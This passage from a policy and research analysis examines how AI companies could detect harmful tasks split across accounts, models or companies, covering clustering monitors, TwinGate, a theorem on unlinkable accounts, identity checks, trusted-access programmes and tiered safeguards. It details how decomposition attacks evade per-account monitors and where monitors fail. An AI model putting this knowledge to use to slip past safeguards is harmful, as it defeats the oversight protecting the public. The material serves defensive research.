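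Both companies are now trying to connect conversations without reading them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which the company planned to start rolling out in September. Automated software examines related conversations, which stay either on the customer's own infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a suspected problem. It can act on this signal, but its staff can't check whether the signal is correct unless the customer shares the conversation.

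Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, except that customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts and review the flags themselves, without anyone at Anthropic needing to look. This is a sensible way to catch a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password, but it offers less protection if the people who receive the flags are involved. Customers also have to sort out false alarms. At the rate implied by Magnet's scores, a bank with 10,000 users would have to clear about 360 innocent people.

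Competition makes strict retention hard to sustain. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic called retention essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests. It also expected the policy to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI announced its zero-retention alternative the following week. Anthropic has since waived retention for eligible customers of the Fable models until its own system is ready, giving up the stored records it had called essential.

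## Monitoring across accounts that cannot be linked

A record of each account stops being useful when one person spreads a task over several accounts, because each record then contains only a part or two of the task. Sun and colleagues, whose artificial programming tasks appeared among the experiments on refused tasks, distinguish what a company can see from what it needs to know. A linkable group is a set of requests that the company can tell come from the same source, for instance by their account, timing or network route. An access coalition is a set of requests whose answers reach the same party, whether or not the company can tell.

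Access coalitions and linkable groups do not always match. Someone with three unconnected accounts is one access coalition, but their requests form three linkable groups. If a library lets all its visitors use one account, their requests form one linkable group but come from many access coalitions. A monitor that examines one account at a time can miss the person with three accounts and raise a false alarm about the library.

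### One log, two explanations

Suppose a town hides a prize for a treasure hunt and lets each household ask an AI assistant about one clue. Anyone who gets all three answers can walk straight to the prize. One afternoon, three new accounts ask one question each:

| Account | Question | Who gets the answer, if one person is cheating | Who gets the answer, if nobody is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which park is it in? | Ana | Ana |
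| 2 | Which path is it on? | Ana | Ben |
| 3 | Which bench is it under? | Ana | Chloe |

The company sees only the first two columns, which are identical in both cases, so any monitor that works from this log must treat the cases alike. It makes the same decision about the first question, so the log is still identical when the second arrives, and this holds for every later question. If it refuses the third question, it stops Ana from cheating in one case and needlessly turns Chloe away in the other.

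Sun and colleagues prove that this holds for any monitor, including one that makes random choices. They also prove that further analysis of the same requests doesn't help. The company could draft the answers before deciding, examine the model's internal activity or have a better model reread everything, but it would get the same results in both cases. It would need other information, such as proof of who owns the accounts.

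Real logs often contain hints. Ana might write all three questions in the same odd style, or send them within a minute of each other. Sun and colleagues let the monitor use all of these hints. The example shows only that a log may not contain enough of them, so the practical question is how much a monitor can achieve with the hints it has.

### Grouping similar requests from different accounts

In 2025, Brown and colleagues tested a stateful defence that still depends on accounts. Like the short memory that Isak and Dressman compared with Magnet, it keeps a list of each user's most suspicious requests for a language model to judge. The list holds up to 30 requests. It raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller model trained for the job. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one,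 so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Even with the list, 81% to 87% of the defence's flags were false alarms when the researchers set it to catch 90% of harmful cases. (The paper labels these figures false-positive rates, but each is exactly one minus the precision, so they appear to be the share of flags that were wrong.) The paper acknowledges that the defence needs a stable account identifier and that a determined person could use several accounts. In the treasure hunt, the defence would keep three separate lists with one innocent question in each.

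In 2026, Brown and colleagues introduced a monitor that groups requests by similarity instead of by account. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 mini reads each new request with the conversation so far and scores how suspicious it is, from 0 to 1.
2. Another model turns the conversation into a list of numbers, with similar conversations getting similar lists. The software adds the conversation to the most similar existing cluster, whichever accounts the cluster's other conversations came from. If no cluster is similar enough, it starts a new one.
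3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates, and the software adds up the highest scores.
4. If the total passes a threshold, GPT-4.1 mini reads the new request together with the cluster's most suspicious conversations and decides whether to refuse it. This also happens when the new request looks suspicious by itself, but not suspicious enough to refuse outright.

Several moderate scores can therefore trigger a review together when none would alone. For example, five conversations that score 0.4 each add up to 2, which is more than any single conversation could score.

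Clusters also keep the monitor fast. If a company has stored 10,000 conversations in 200 clusters, the software compares a new request with 200 cluster averages instead of 10,000 conversations. For about 99% of requests, the monitor added almost no delay compared with one that reads each conversation separately. The second reading delayed the rest.

### What the clustering monitor caught

Brown and colleagues hid divided attacks on security exercises among harmless conversations from coding and web-browsing agents, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each attack conversation. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation counted as blocked if the monitor refused anything in it.

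| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

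Clustering helped at both traffic levels. With 100 harmless conversations per attack conversation, it caught 85% of attacks while blocking less than half as many harmless conversations as the ordinary monitor.

An attack counts as caught even if the monitor refuses only its last step, so Brown and colleagues also measured time to detection, the number of steps an attacker takes before a refusal. For the slowest detections (apparently the 99th percentile), this was 25.4 harmful steps with clustering and 37.2 with the ordinary monitor. Missed attacks count at their full length, so part of this improvement comes from clustering missing fewer attacks.

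Brown and colleagues report that clustering's advantage narrows as ordinary traffic grows very large, but the published figures don't show this directly. The gap between the monitors was 6 to 12 percentage points at the lower traffic level and about 11 at the higher one, measured with different shares of harmless conversations blocked. Catching about 85% of attacks did require blocking a larger share of harmless conversations at the higher traffic level, 4.3% compared with roughly 3% at the lower one. This is probably because more traffic brings more harmless conversations that resemble parts of an attack.

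A large service would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so the cost there would probably be higher still.

Six people with full access to the monitor's workings then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of it. They found that it sometimes scattered related conversations over neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous conversations stayed in its memory too long and caused false blocks. The final version checks several related clusters and passes on only the most suspicious conversations. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variations of the same attempt across accounts. But Brown and colleagues say that it doesn't solve the problem, and that an attacker who works hard enough can still complete part of a task.

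### Ignoring accounts altogether

Clustering by similarity works less well when the parts of a task have little in common. "Which park is it in?" and "Which bench is it under?" could easily come from different tasks. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, tried to detect the common purpose behind such requests without using any account information. (Bowen Sun led both this paper and the later one on unlinkable accounts.)

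TwinGate uses two encoders, which are small models that turn a text into a list of numbers. One encoder captures a request's plain meaning. The researchers trained the other on harmful tasks that language models had already divided. The training pulled the parts of each harmful task together and pushed harmless requests away from them. When a new request arrives, TwinGate compares it with all the earlier requests in its memory:

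- If the request means almost the same as an earlier one, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision.
- If not, but the second encoder finds its purpose very close to that of an earlier request, TwinGate blocks it.
- Otherwise, TwinGate allows it.

In a test on tasks it had not seen in training, TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of the harmful tasks and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A monitor that read a fixed window of recent requests blocked more than 10% of harmless requests. TwinGate needs an earlier part to match against, so it usually lets the first part through. In one test, the first block came on average at part 2.65, after the attacker had received one or two answers.

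TwinGate is also fast enough for a busy service. On four graphics processors, it handled more than 1,700 requests a second, and 99% of them took less than 0.3 seconds. The check can run while the main model is still reading the prompt. One processor's memory holds about six million past requests, or roughly an hour of traffic at that speed. Merging similar entries could extend this to about four hours with little loss of accuracy, but keeping requests for longer than that would need more hardware.

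TwinGate's low false-block rate depends on the harmless requests in the test. The same models divided the harmful and harmless tasks, so TwinGate could not just learn to recognise a model's style. But the test did not match each attack request with harmless requests for the same information. It therefore shows that TwinGate can distinguish parts of harmful tasks from other requests, but not that it can distinguish Ana from Chloe.

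### How many honest users a company must turn away

Sun and colleagues calculated the best any monitor could do when honest users ask for the same things as the attacker. Suppose 40 honest households besides Ana ask about the park, 12 about the path and 5 about the bench. The company can stop her by withholding any one of the three answers. Withholding the bench answer affects the fewest honest households, but the company can't tell her bench question from the other five. To be certain of stopping her, it has to refuse all six and turn away five honest households.

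If the company will turn away at most two honest households on average, it can refuse all the bench questions with 40% probability and otherwise answer them all. Ana then succeeds 60% of the time. No other rule does better, because each of the five honest questions is as likely to be refused as Ana's.

The theorem extends this reasoning to many tasks. For each task, take the part that the fewest legitimate users ask for and count their requests. D is the sum of these counts, the number of legitimate requests the company must block to stop every task. If B is the number it blocks on average, then

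lowest attack success rate = max(0, 1 − B/D)

In the treasure hunt, B is 2 and D is 5, which gives 60%. With several tasks, the rate equals the highest rate for any single task. The company can reach this minimum by making one secret random choice for all the tasks, either to block the cheapest part of every task or to block nothing. If it chose separately for each task, at least one would be more likely to get through.

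Sun and colleagues applied the formula to 91 programming tasks with a total of 365 parts. In the simplest version, each part had exactly one matching legitimate request, so stopping a task meant blocking one legitimate request, and D was 91. Stopping every task meant blocking 91 of the 365 legitimate requests, or about 25%. If the company blocked at most 1% of them, B would be 3.65, and the attack success rate would be at least 96%.

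The researchers also had models write 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts, with 10 to 53 for each part. Full protection then required blocking 17.5% of the legitimate requests. This share was lower because the number of legitimate requests varied between parts, and the company could block the part of each task that had the fewest. If the company could block at most 1% of legitimate requests, the attack success rate would still be at least 94%.

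These are percentages of legitimate requests for the same parts, not of all traffic. In one traffic mix in the paper, such requests made up 0.061% of harmless traffic. A monitor with exact information about what each request supplied could stop every attack there by blocking about 0.016% of harmless requests. A company might accept that, but the blocked requests would come from a small group of people with legitimate reasons to ask, such as security engineers.

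### What the theorem assumes

The result depends on five assumptions:

- **The attacker tries each part once.** This favours the company. Repeated attempts weaken the defence further.
- **The listed parts are the only way to complete the task.** This also favours the company. If Ana could learn the bench some other way, refusing her question would achieve nothing.
- **Each legitimate request matches only one part of one task.** This makes protection look more expensive than it may be, because blocking a part that several tasks share can stop them all. When the researchers assumed that 80% of the parts were shared, the cost of full protection fell from 17.5% to 13.4%.
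- **The company knows which part each request supplies and which part of each task has the fewest legitimate requests.** This strongly favours the company, since real monitors have to guess both from the wording.
- **The attacker's request looks like the legitimate ones.** Given everything the company can see, each of the matching requests is equally likely to be the attacker's.

The argument depends mostly on the last assumption, which can fail because of something as simple as the age of an account. Suppose the same local guide asks about the bench every week on behalf of visitors. The company can turn the guide away the first time, answer from then on, and keep refusing new accounts. Ana gets no answer because her account is new, and the guide misses only the first answer.

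Sun and colleagues tested this by assigning all the legitimate requests for each part to one regular user. The company chose one part of each task and refused the first request for that part from any new account. This stopped every attack and blocked one request from each of the 91 regular users, or 0.8% of the 11,393 legitimate requests. When every legitimate request came from a new account, the same protection blocked 17.5% of them. Both versions used the same requests, so the difference came entirely from how they were distributed among accounts.

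Real customers presumably fall between these extremes. In several hundred random arrangements, blocking 1% of legitimate requests left a median attack success rate of 80%, with most results between 36% and 91%. Nobody knows which arrangement best resembles a real service, because public data don't show which accounts belong together or who combines the answers.

### Ten policies under the same limits

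Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies, including one with no defence. They limited false blocks to 1% of legitimate requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated requests. They chose each monitor's threshold on one group of tasks and tested it on another. All ten policies stayed within the 0.5% limit, so the table omits it.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate requests for the same parts blocked |
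|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Word patterns in the current request | 94.6% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian, a public safety classifier | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor based on Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Comparison with descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% |
| Neutral record of what each request supplies | 100% | 0% |
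| Matching requests to known parts | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Exact knowledge of parts, with all accounts pooled | 0% | 22.3% |

Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked more than 1% of the legitimate requests. The running summary was the best policy within both limits, but it stopped only 2.4% of the attacks.

A score of 100% can mean that a monitor was set to block nothing, rather than that it checked the attacks and found nothing wrong. The researchers used such a setting for TwinGate and the clustering monitor because they found no useful threshold within the limits. TwinGate settings that met only the 1% limit blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated requests.

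The test also put several monitors at a disadvantage. The version of TwinGate in the table read only the first 64 tokens of each request, less than 5% of a typical one. A repaired version that read more still blocked nothing within the limits. The four monitors that used a language model as a judge, including the clustering monitor, relied on a small model and read only the first 400 characters. In almost every legitimate request, those characters contained background text added by the researchers' generator, and the question came too late for the judge to read it. I would therefore not treat the table as a ranking of these designs.

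The last row is stronger evidence because that monitor was given the exact part each request supplied. When it treated all the accounts as one user, it stopped every attack but blocked 22.3% of the legitimate requests. When it kept a separate record for each account, it blocked no legitimate requests but stopped no attacks. A hypothetical monitor that was also told who received each answer would stop every attack without blocking any legitimate requests, and better understanding of the requests can't replace that information.

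### Why the two papers reach different results

The clustering monitor caught 66% to 87% of attacks in Brown and colleagues' tests, while a version of it caught none in Sun and colleagues'. The tests differed in several ways:

| | Brown and colleagues (2026) | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless traffic | Conversations from coding and web-browsing agents | Requests for the same parts as the attacks, plus unrelated requests |
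| Attacks | Security exercises divided among agents | Programming tasks whose parts a service would answer separately |
| What the monitor reads | Whole conversations, including the agent's actions | Requests only |
| False blocks | 1.5–4.3% of harmless conversations | At most 1% of matching requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones |

The limits on false blocks explain some of the difference. Even the most cautious published setting of the clustering monitor blocked 1.47% of harmless conversations, about three times the limit that Sun and colleagues set for unrelated requests. The comparison is rough because a conversation can contain many requests and counts as blocked if the monitor refuses any of them.

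But letting the monitors block more legitimate requests would not have made them effective in Sun and colleagues' tests. The researchers used 11 groups of tasks that were new to the monitors and chose the best threshold after the fact. When up to 10% of the matching legitimate requests could be blocked, at least 60% of attacks still succeeded. Stopping every attack required blocking 65% of those legitimate requests.

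The attacks and the harmless traffic probably matter more. In Brown and colleagues' tests, a monitor that read one conversation at a time caught 55% to 75% of the attacks at the lower false-block rates, so many parts must have looked suspicious on their own, and clustering could combine those clues. The researchers took the harmless conversations from existing collections, without selecting for people who wanted the same pieces for legitimate reasons. Sun and colleagues deliberately removed both advantages by using attack requests that a service would answer individually and mixing them with legitimate requests for the same things.

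The two results are therefore compatible. Brown and colleagues show that grouping requests across accounts helps when the parts of an attack leave traces that ordinary traffic lacks, while Sun and colleagues test attacks without those traces. However, the legitimate requests in Sun and colleagues' test are artificial, and they chose how many to include. When they included one for each attack request, one monitor cut the attack success rate to 40%. With about twelve, no monitor within the limits brought it below 99%.

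Which result better predicts how well a company could protect a restricted capability depends on who else requests its parts. If thousands of new customers request every part, a company that can't link accounts must either turn many of them away or let most attacks through. But if hardly anyone else requests one essential part, or only familiar customers do, the company can guard that part while turning away few legitimate customers. The company can use its own records to estimate how many new customers request each part, even if it can't link accounts.

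## Identity checks and evidence shared between companies

The company in the treasure hunt can't always tell Ana from honest households using its request log, so it needs information from outside the log. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) lists some of this information. To widen access responsibly, OpenAI wants more confidence about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

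### What a company could ask users for

Proof of identity would link accounts that belong to the same person. If every household had to show a passport, a monitor could put Ana's three questions in one record. But if two friends had asked questions for her, the company would see three real people with one question each, which looks the same as honest use. An identity check also shows only who opened an account, so the company needs secure sign-in to check who is using it. These checks burden every honest user, especially people who have no passport or have good reason not to hand one over.

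Charging a fee for each account makes extra accounts more expensive, though it doesn't identify their owners. At $20 an account, Ana would pay $60 for her three accounts, and each honest household would pay $20 for one. She would probably give up if the prize were worth $50. If it were worth $5,000, the fee would hardly matter to her, so fees work least well against the people a company worries about most. The fee might still deter a household that was only mildly curious.

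To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic also bills users for certain requests that its classifiers block before the model has answered, according to its help page about model switching. The charge covers only biology, distillation and frontier model development, where the classifiers make the fewest mistakes, which limits how often honest users pay for a wrongful refusal. But someone whose subtasks all get answered never pays the charge.

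A company can also tie permission to a stated project. If Ben has registered as the person who repairs the park's furniture, his question about the bench makes sense, and questions about bank vaults would stand out. This is hard on people who can't describe their work in advance, such as hobbyists and students. It also fails if the project is invented, or if it is real but requires the same information as the misuse. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms. Anyone can type such a claim into a prompt, but it is harder to support with documents.

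Controls on outputs come closest to addressing the problem of not knowing who receives each answer. A company can forbid customers by contract to resell access or pass on raw answers, which mainly burdens businesses that want to build products on the model. But the company can't see where an answer goes after a customer receives it, so it depends on the customer's honesty and on whatever it can find out later.

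### Programmes for vetted users

Trusted access programmes combine all of these. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and divided it into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red in August. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three levels since October. Penetration testing, listed in the table, means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission.

| Level | Who can apply | Main uses |
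|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, such as analysing malware and responding to incidents |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, including checking whether suspected flaws are real |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
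| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids |

OpenAI says individuals who want Daybreak Blue need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key for signing in. A stolen password is not enough to sign in without the key. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for details such as a business registration number.

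Both companies limit where approved users can work with fewer safeguards. OpenAI approves a particular workspace or developer project, and the usual safeguards apply until an approved user or administrator turns on the reduced ones. Anthropic limits its higher levels to members of the team named in the application. An in-house testing team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand.

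Anthropic's rules on what customers can do with outputs go further than a ban on resale. A security firm that wants to use the programme for clients needs a second approval. Under one arrangement, the firm's staff run the model and review the finished work, and the client never sees raw output. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model themselves. OpenAI doesn't let ordinary Daybreak members serve outside customers, but Axios reports that partners such as IBM and Cisco may build the models into their security products.

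These conditions exclude some legitimate users. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar credentials can get Red Team Access only if it has been a registered business for at least a year, has two certified testers and can show evidence of recent work. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but says high demand is causing delays. The problem is worse in emergencies. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says that people responding to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had been unable to use frontier models. He thinks Daybreak Blue fixes this, though it presumably helps only defenders who apply before they need it.

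Through its Life Sciences Verification Program, Anthropic gives vetted organisations access to its most capable models for their own research and development. The company has published less about the program's conditions.

All these programmes check people who want more access, but someone attempting a decomposition may want only the access ordinary users already have. The programmes can still help indirectly by moving legitimate requests out of ordinary traffic. In the treasure hunt, the company stopped Ana only 40% of the time when it turned away an average of two of the five honest households that asked about the bench. If three of the five had registered, the company could have answered those three and refused every unregistered household. It would still have turned away two honest households, but it would have stopped Ana every time.

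This works only if most people with a legitimate need register and Ana can't. It would therefore work better for specialised questions that mainly professionals ask than for questions that thousands of students also ask.

### What companies know about ordinary users

Ordinary users rarely have to prove who they are. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company is introducing checks for "a few use cases", such as access to certain capabilities. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company "occasionally" needs more information. Neither company gives the share of users it has checked. Anthropic's share was probably low in June, when the company couldn't tell which users the export controls barred.

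Anthropic also considers "account trust signals" when deciding whether to block a request, but doesn't list them. With such signals, a company could tell a regular customer from a new account without asking for a passport. The test with regular users showed that this can sharply reduce the number of honest people a company has to turn away.

Checking everyone would create a large collection of sensitive documents. Persona, the firm that runs Anthropic's identity checks, stores the images, and Anthropic can view them there when needed, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic promises to use the data only to confirm who people are and to meet legal and safety obligations. It doesn't say whether that includes looking for one person behind several accounts, which a monitor for divided tasks would need to do.

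### When the requests go to different companies

Suppose Ana asks three companies one question each under her own name. Each company has checked her passport and keeps perfect records, yet each sees only one harmless question. If she asks an open-weight model on her own computer one of the questions instead, no company sees that question.

Companies could deal with part of this problem by warning each other. If one company caught Ana, the others could search their own records for her and refuse the remaining questions. But one of them has to become suspicious first, and they need a common way to identify her. A passport number would work, but Anthropic promises not to share identity data with anyone besides Persona unless the law requires it.

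The main arrangement for sharing evidence is run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what it covers:

- weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards
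- threats, such as information about possible attackers and their methods
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, including profiling attackers and improving systems that detect misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use requests in biology and cybersecurity.

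This should help a company recognise an attack that another member has already identified. It is much less suited to detecting a task whose parts all look harmless, because companies would have to pool large numbers of requests that none of them had flagged. The Forum deliberately keeps its agreement narrower than that. Its director took the same view before a House subcommittee in June, recommending a focus on "signal rather than volume" so that important warnings don't get lost (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Z.ai and Moonshot, the Chinese companies that developed GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, are not members of the Forum, although it has said it intends to try sharing with other frontier developers.

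Others want new institutions. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an AI threat fusion centre. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in August the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group linked to the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. Meserole prefers to strengthen existing channels because people already trust them.

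The Forum also warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage, or if joining an exchange could oblige them to file formal incident reports. Meserole says companies need clear guidance on what they can tell each other under antitrust and export control law. They also need to know when the public could obtain information they have volunteered to a government agency.

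Privacy is a stronger objection to pooling ordinary requests. A person who shares a private conversation with one company has not agreed to share it with four others. Mistakes would also spread if the companies automatically acted on each other's flags. If five companies each wrongly flagged 1% of honest users, independently of one another, a person who used all five would have about a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged by at least one (1 − 0.99⁵), and could then lose access to all five.

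### The US government's role

A government could collect evidence from every company, but in 2026 the US government concentrated on software flaws and early access to the strongest models. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which ordered agencies to set up a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate their repair (Federal Register, 2026). The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in July (Stanciuc, 2026). Its stated job is to pool and rank flaws in critical infrastructure, not to connect AI users' requests.

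The order also provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can choose those partners together with the government. The order states that its section on the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said the administration was already deciding which organisations got the latest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases.

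According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework requires detailed logs of who uses a model during the government's review. Those logs would help trace a leak from a small group of insiders, but they don't cover the public's requests after release. The government also helps vet some later users, because Anthropic and the government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

Outsiders can't easily judge how the government chooses partners. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished. The Center for American Progress, a policy institute, calls the arrangement functionally equivalent to licensing and objects that Congress never explicitly authorised it. That objection would be stronger if an unpublished framework also gave officials access to the public's conversations with AI.

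### How banks catch divided payments

Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades. US law requires them to report cash transactions above a threshold, which has long been $10,000. Some customers split a large deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report, which is a crime called structuring even if they earned the money honestly. Banks must identify the people who open accounts. They must also add up a day's cash transactions when they know the transactions were made by or for the same person. They report suspicious activity to a single office in the Treasury Department, and the law protects them when they share certain suspicions with each other.

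The blog post *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's cybersecurity programme to the extra checks banks make on higher-risk customers. The comparison is fair, but banks also check their ordinary customers, whereas AI companies check few of theirs and have no common office to report to.

Copying those rules would still leave a difficulty that banks don't have, because answers from AI models have no common unit. Two deposits of $6,000 add up to $12,000, whichever banks receive them. But someone who gets the same recipe twice learns nothing new the second time, while two unremarkable facts may solve a problem together. A law could therefore set a threshold for cash far more easily than for what someone has learned.

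It is also normal to split a large task into several small questions for an AI. Almost everyone who uses AI does this, and companies sell subagents that do it automatically, whereas few people have an honest reason to split a deposit into amounts just below the reporting threshold. If companies reported every such pattern, most reports would be about innocent people and would describe their thoughts and work in far more detail than bank records do.

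Authorities can sometimes freeze or seize money after a bank reports it, but no one can take back an answer that a user has already read. A user can also do part of the work with a capable open-weight model, without involving any company that could file a report, whereas moving a large amount of cash through the financial system usually requires a bank.

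## Which model tiers to restrict

Classifiers, monitoring and identity checks burden honest users, and the burden grows with the number of models they cover. But restricting too few models is risky, because a tier that can't do a dangerous task alone may still be able to do part of it. A company can restrict only its top tier, base each tier's safeguards on that tier's own measured ability, or base them on what the tier can do with orchestration and the other models people can already use.

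### The case for each policy

Restricting only the top tier keeps the cheap models available for everyday work and focuses effort on the model most likely to have an ability that nobody else offers. This works if the dangerous task can't be split into easier parts, because then no number of weaker models can replace the restricted one.

Restricting only the top tier has a weakness, because a model's tier shows its rank among the company's models rather than its ability. OpenAI describes Sol, Terra and Luna as lasting tiers that "can advance on their own cadence", so the lowest tier can keep its name while becoming much more capable. On OpenAI's internal security exercises, GPT-5.6 Luna did better than GPT-5.4, which had come out four months earlier. A company that had restricted GPT-5.4 as its best model and then left Luna open as its worst would have restricted the weaker model.

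Matching safeguards to ability avoids this mistake. A tier gets a classifier when tests show that it can do something dangerous, regardless of its place in the range. Companies already have tests for single models, but those tests can miss what a model contributes to a combination, such as the pairs of strong and weak models that Jones and colleagues studied.

Jones and colleagues concluded that testing a model in isolation is not enough, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. In one of their pairs of models, the helper answers only harmless-looking questions, so it could pass an ordinary safety test. Testers need to measure how much a model adds to the models an attacker already has. That result can become outdated even if the tested model doesn't change, because another developer may release a better model to pair with it.

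Taken literally, a policy based on combinations would restrict every model. GLM-5.3 can build exploits by itself, so any pair that includes it can too, even if the other model contributes almost nothing. Testers therefore have to measure how much the new tier adds to what its partner can do alone. They also can't test every combination, because ten models form 1,013 groups of two or more, and people can organise each group in many ways. A company would have to choose a few strong partners, probably the best open-weight models, and accept that it will miss some combinations.

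### How OpenAI and Anthropic rate their tiers

GPT-5.6 was the first generation in which OpenAI rated the smaller models High as well as the largest one, in both cybersecurity and biology. In cybersecurity, High means a model removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automatically finding and exploiting important flaws. In biology, it means a model can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. OpenAI applied the biology rating as a precaution after results passed its warning levels on three of four tests.

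A High rating covers a wide range of ability, which is why only Sol and Terra have activation classifiers. All three tiers have a fast filter that sends sensitive topics to a more careful reviewing model. On the security exercises, Sol scored 96.7%, Terra scored between Sol and GPT-5.5, and Luna scored between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. On a 60-question biology test, Terra scored highest when OpenAI counted refusals as correct, but with so few questions, the difference could be chance.

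To rule out the higher Critical rating, OpenAI had Sol spend several days searching widely used software for serious flaws, using a system that pursued many lines of investigation at once. Sol did not produce a complete attack of the kind the rating requires. OpenAI concluded that Terra and Luna, which did worse on other tests, could not produce one either.

This test used orchestration. According to OpenAI, Sol searched broadly enough but lacked judgement about which leads to pursue and how to develop them. More copies of Luna would probably not have supplied that judgement. However, the inference from Sol to the smaller models in its family applies only to each model working alone, not to a team that gets the missing judgement from another company's model.

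Later cybersecurity ratings show how quickly an ability can move down the range:

| Generation | Highest tier | Lower tiers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Sol: High | Terra and Luna: High |
| GPT-6 (September 2026) | Astra: Critical | Sol and Luna: High |
| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | Astra: Critical | Sol: Critical |

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Sol and Luna received the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 namesakes. Eight weeks after GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out, GPT-6.2 Sol reached the rating that had distinguished Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra now differ in another category, AI self-improvement, in which only Astra is rated High.

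Anthropic says its "safeguards are built to match the capabilities of a model." OpenAI assigns a broad level and then tailors the safeguards, while Anthropic decides field by field which classifiers a model needs. For example, Opus 5.5 has classifiers for some requests about developing frontier language models, but Opus 5 does not. Both companies judge each tier mainly by what it can do alone.

That makes Anthropic's decision to give Opus 5 lighter biology safeguards look vulnerable. Anthropic chose them because Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects, but a person or another model can take over much of the work of keeping such a project on track. The decision is safer if these projects contain steps that Opus 5 can't do at all, and Anthropic's explanation doesn't make clear whether they do.

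### What safety frameworks require

Companies test their models with scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work in a loop. OpenAI used it on GPT-5.6 "where relevant" and called the results "a lower bound for potential capabilities", partly because other scaffolding could bring out more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for versions released that August, describes tests at maximum reasoning effort as giving "an upper bound of capabilities". That can only mean an upper bound across the model's own settings, because increasing one model's reasoning effort doesn't test what it can do in combination with other models.

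The company's general rules take the more cautious view. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the 2025 version as regarding "any one-time capability elicitation" as a lower bound. (Elicitation means getting a model to show the best it can do.)

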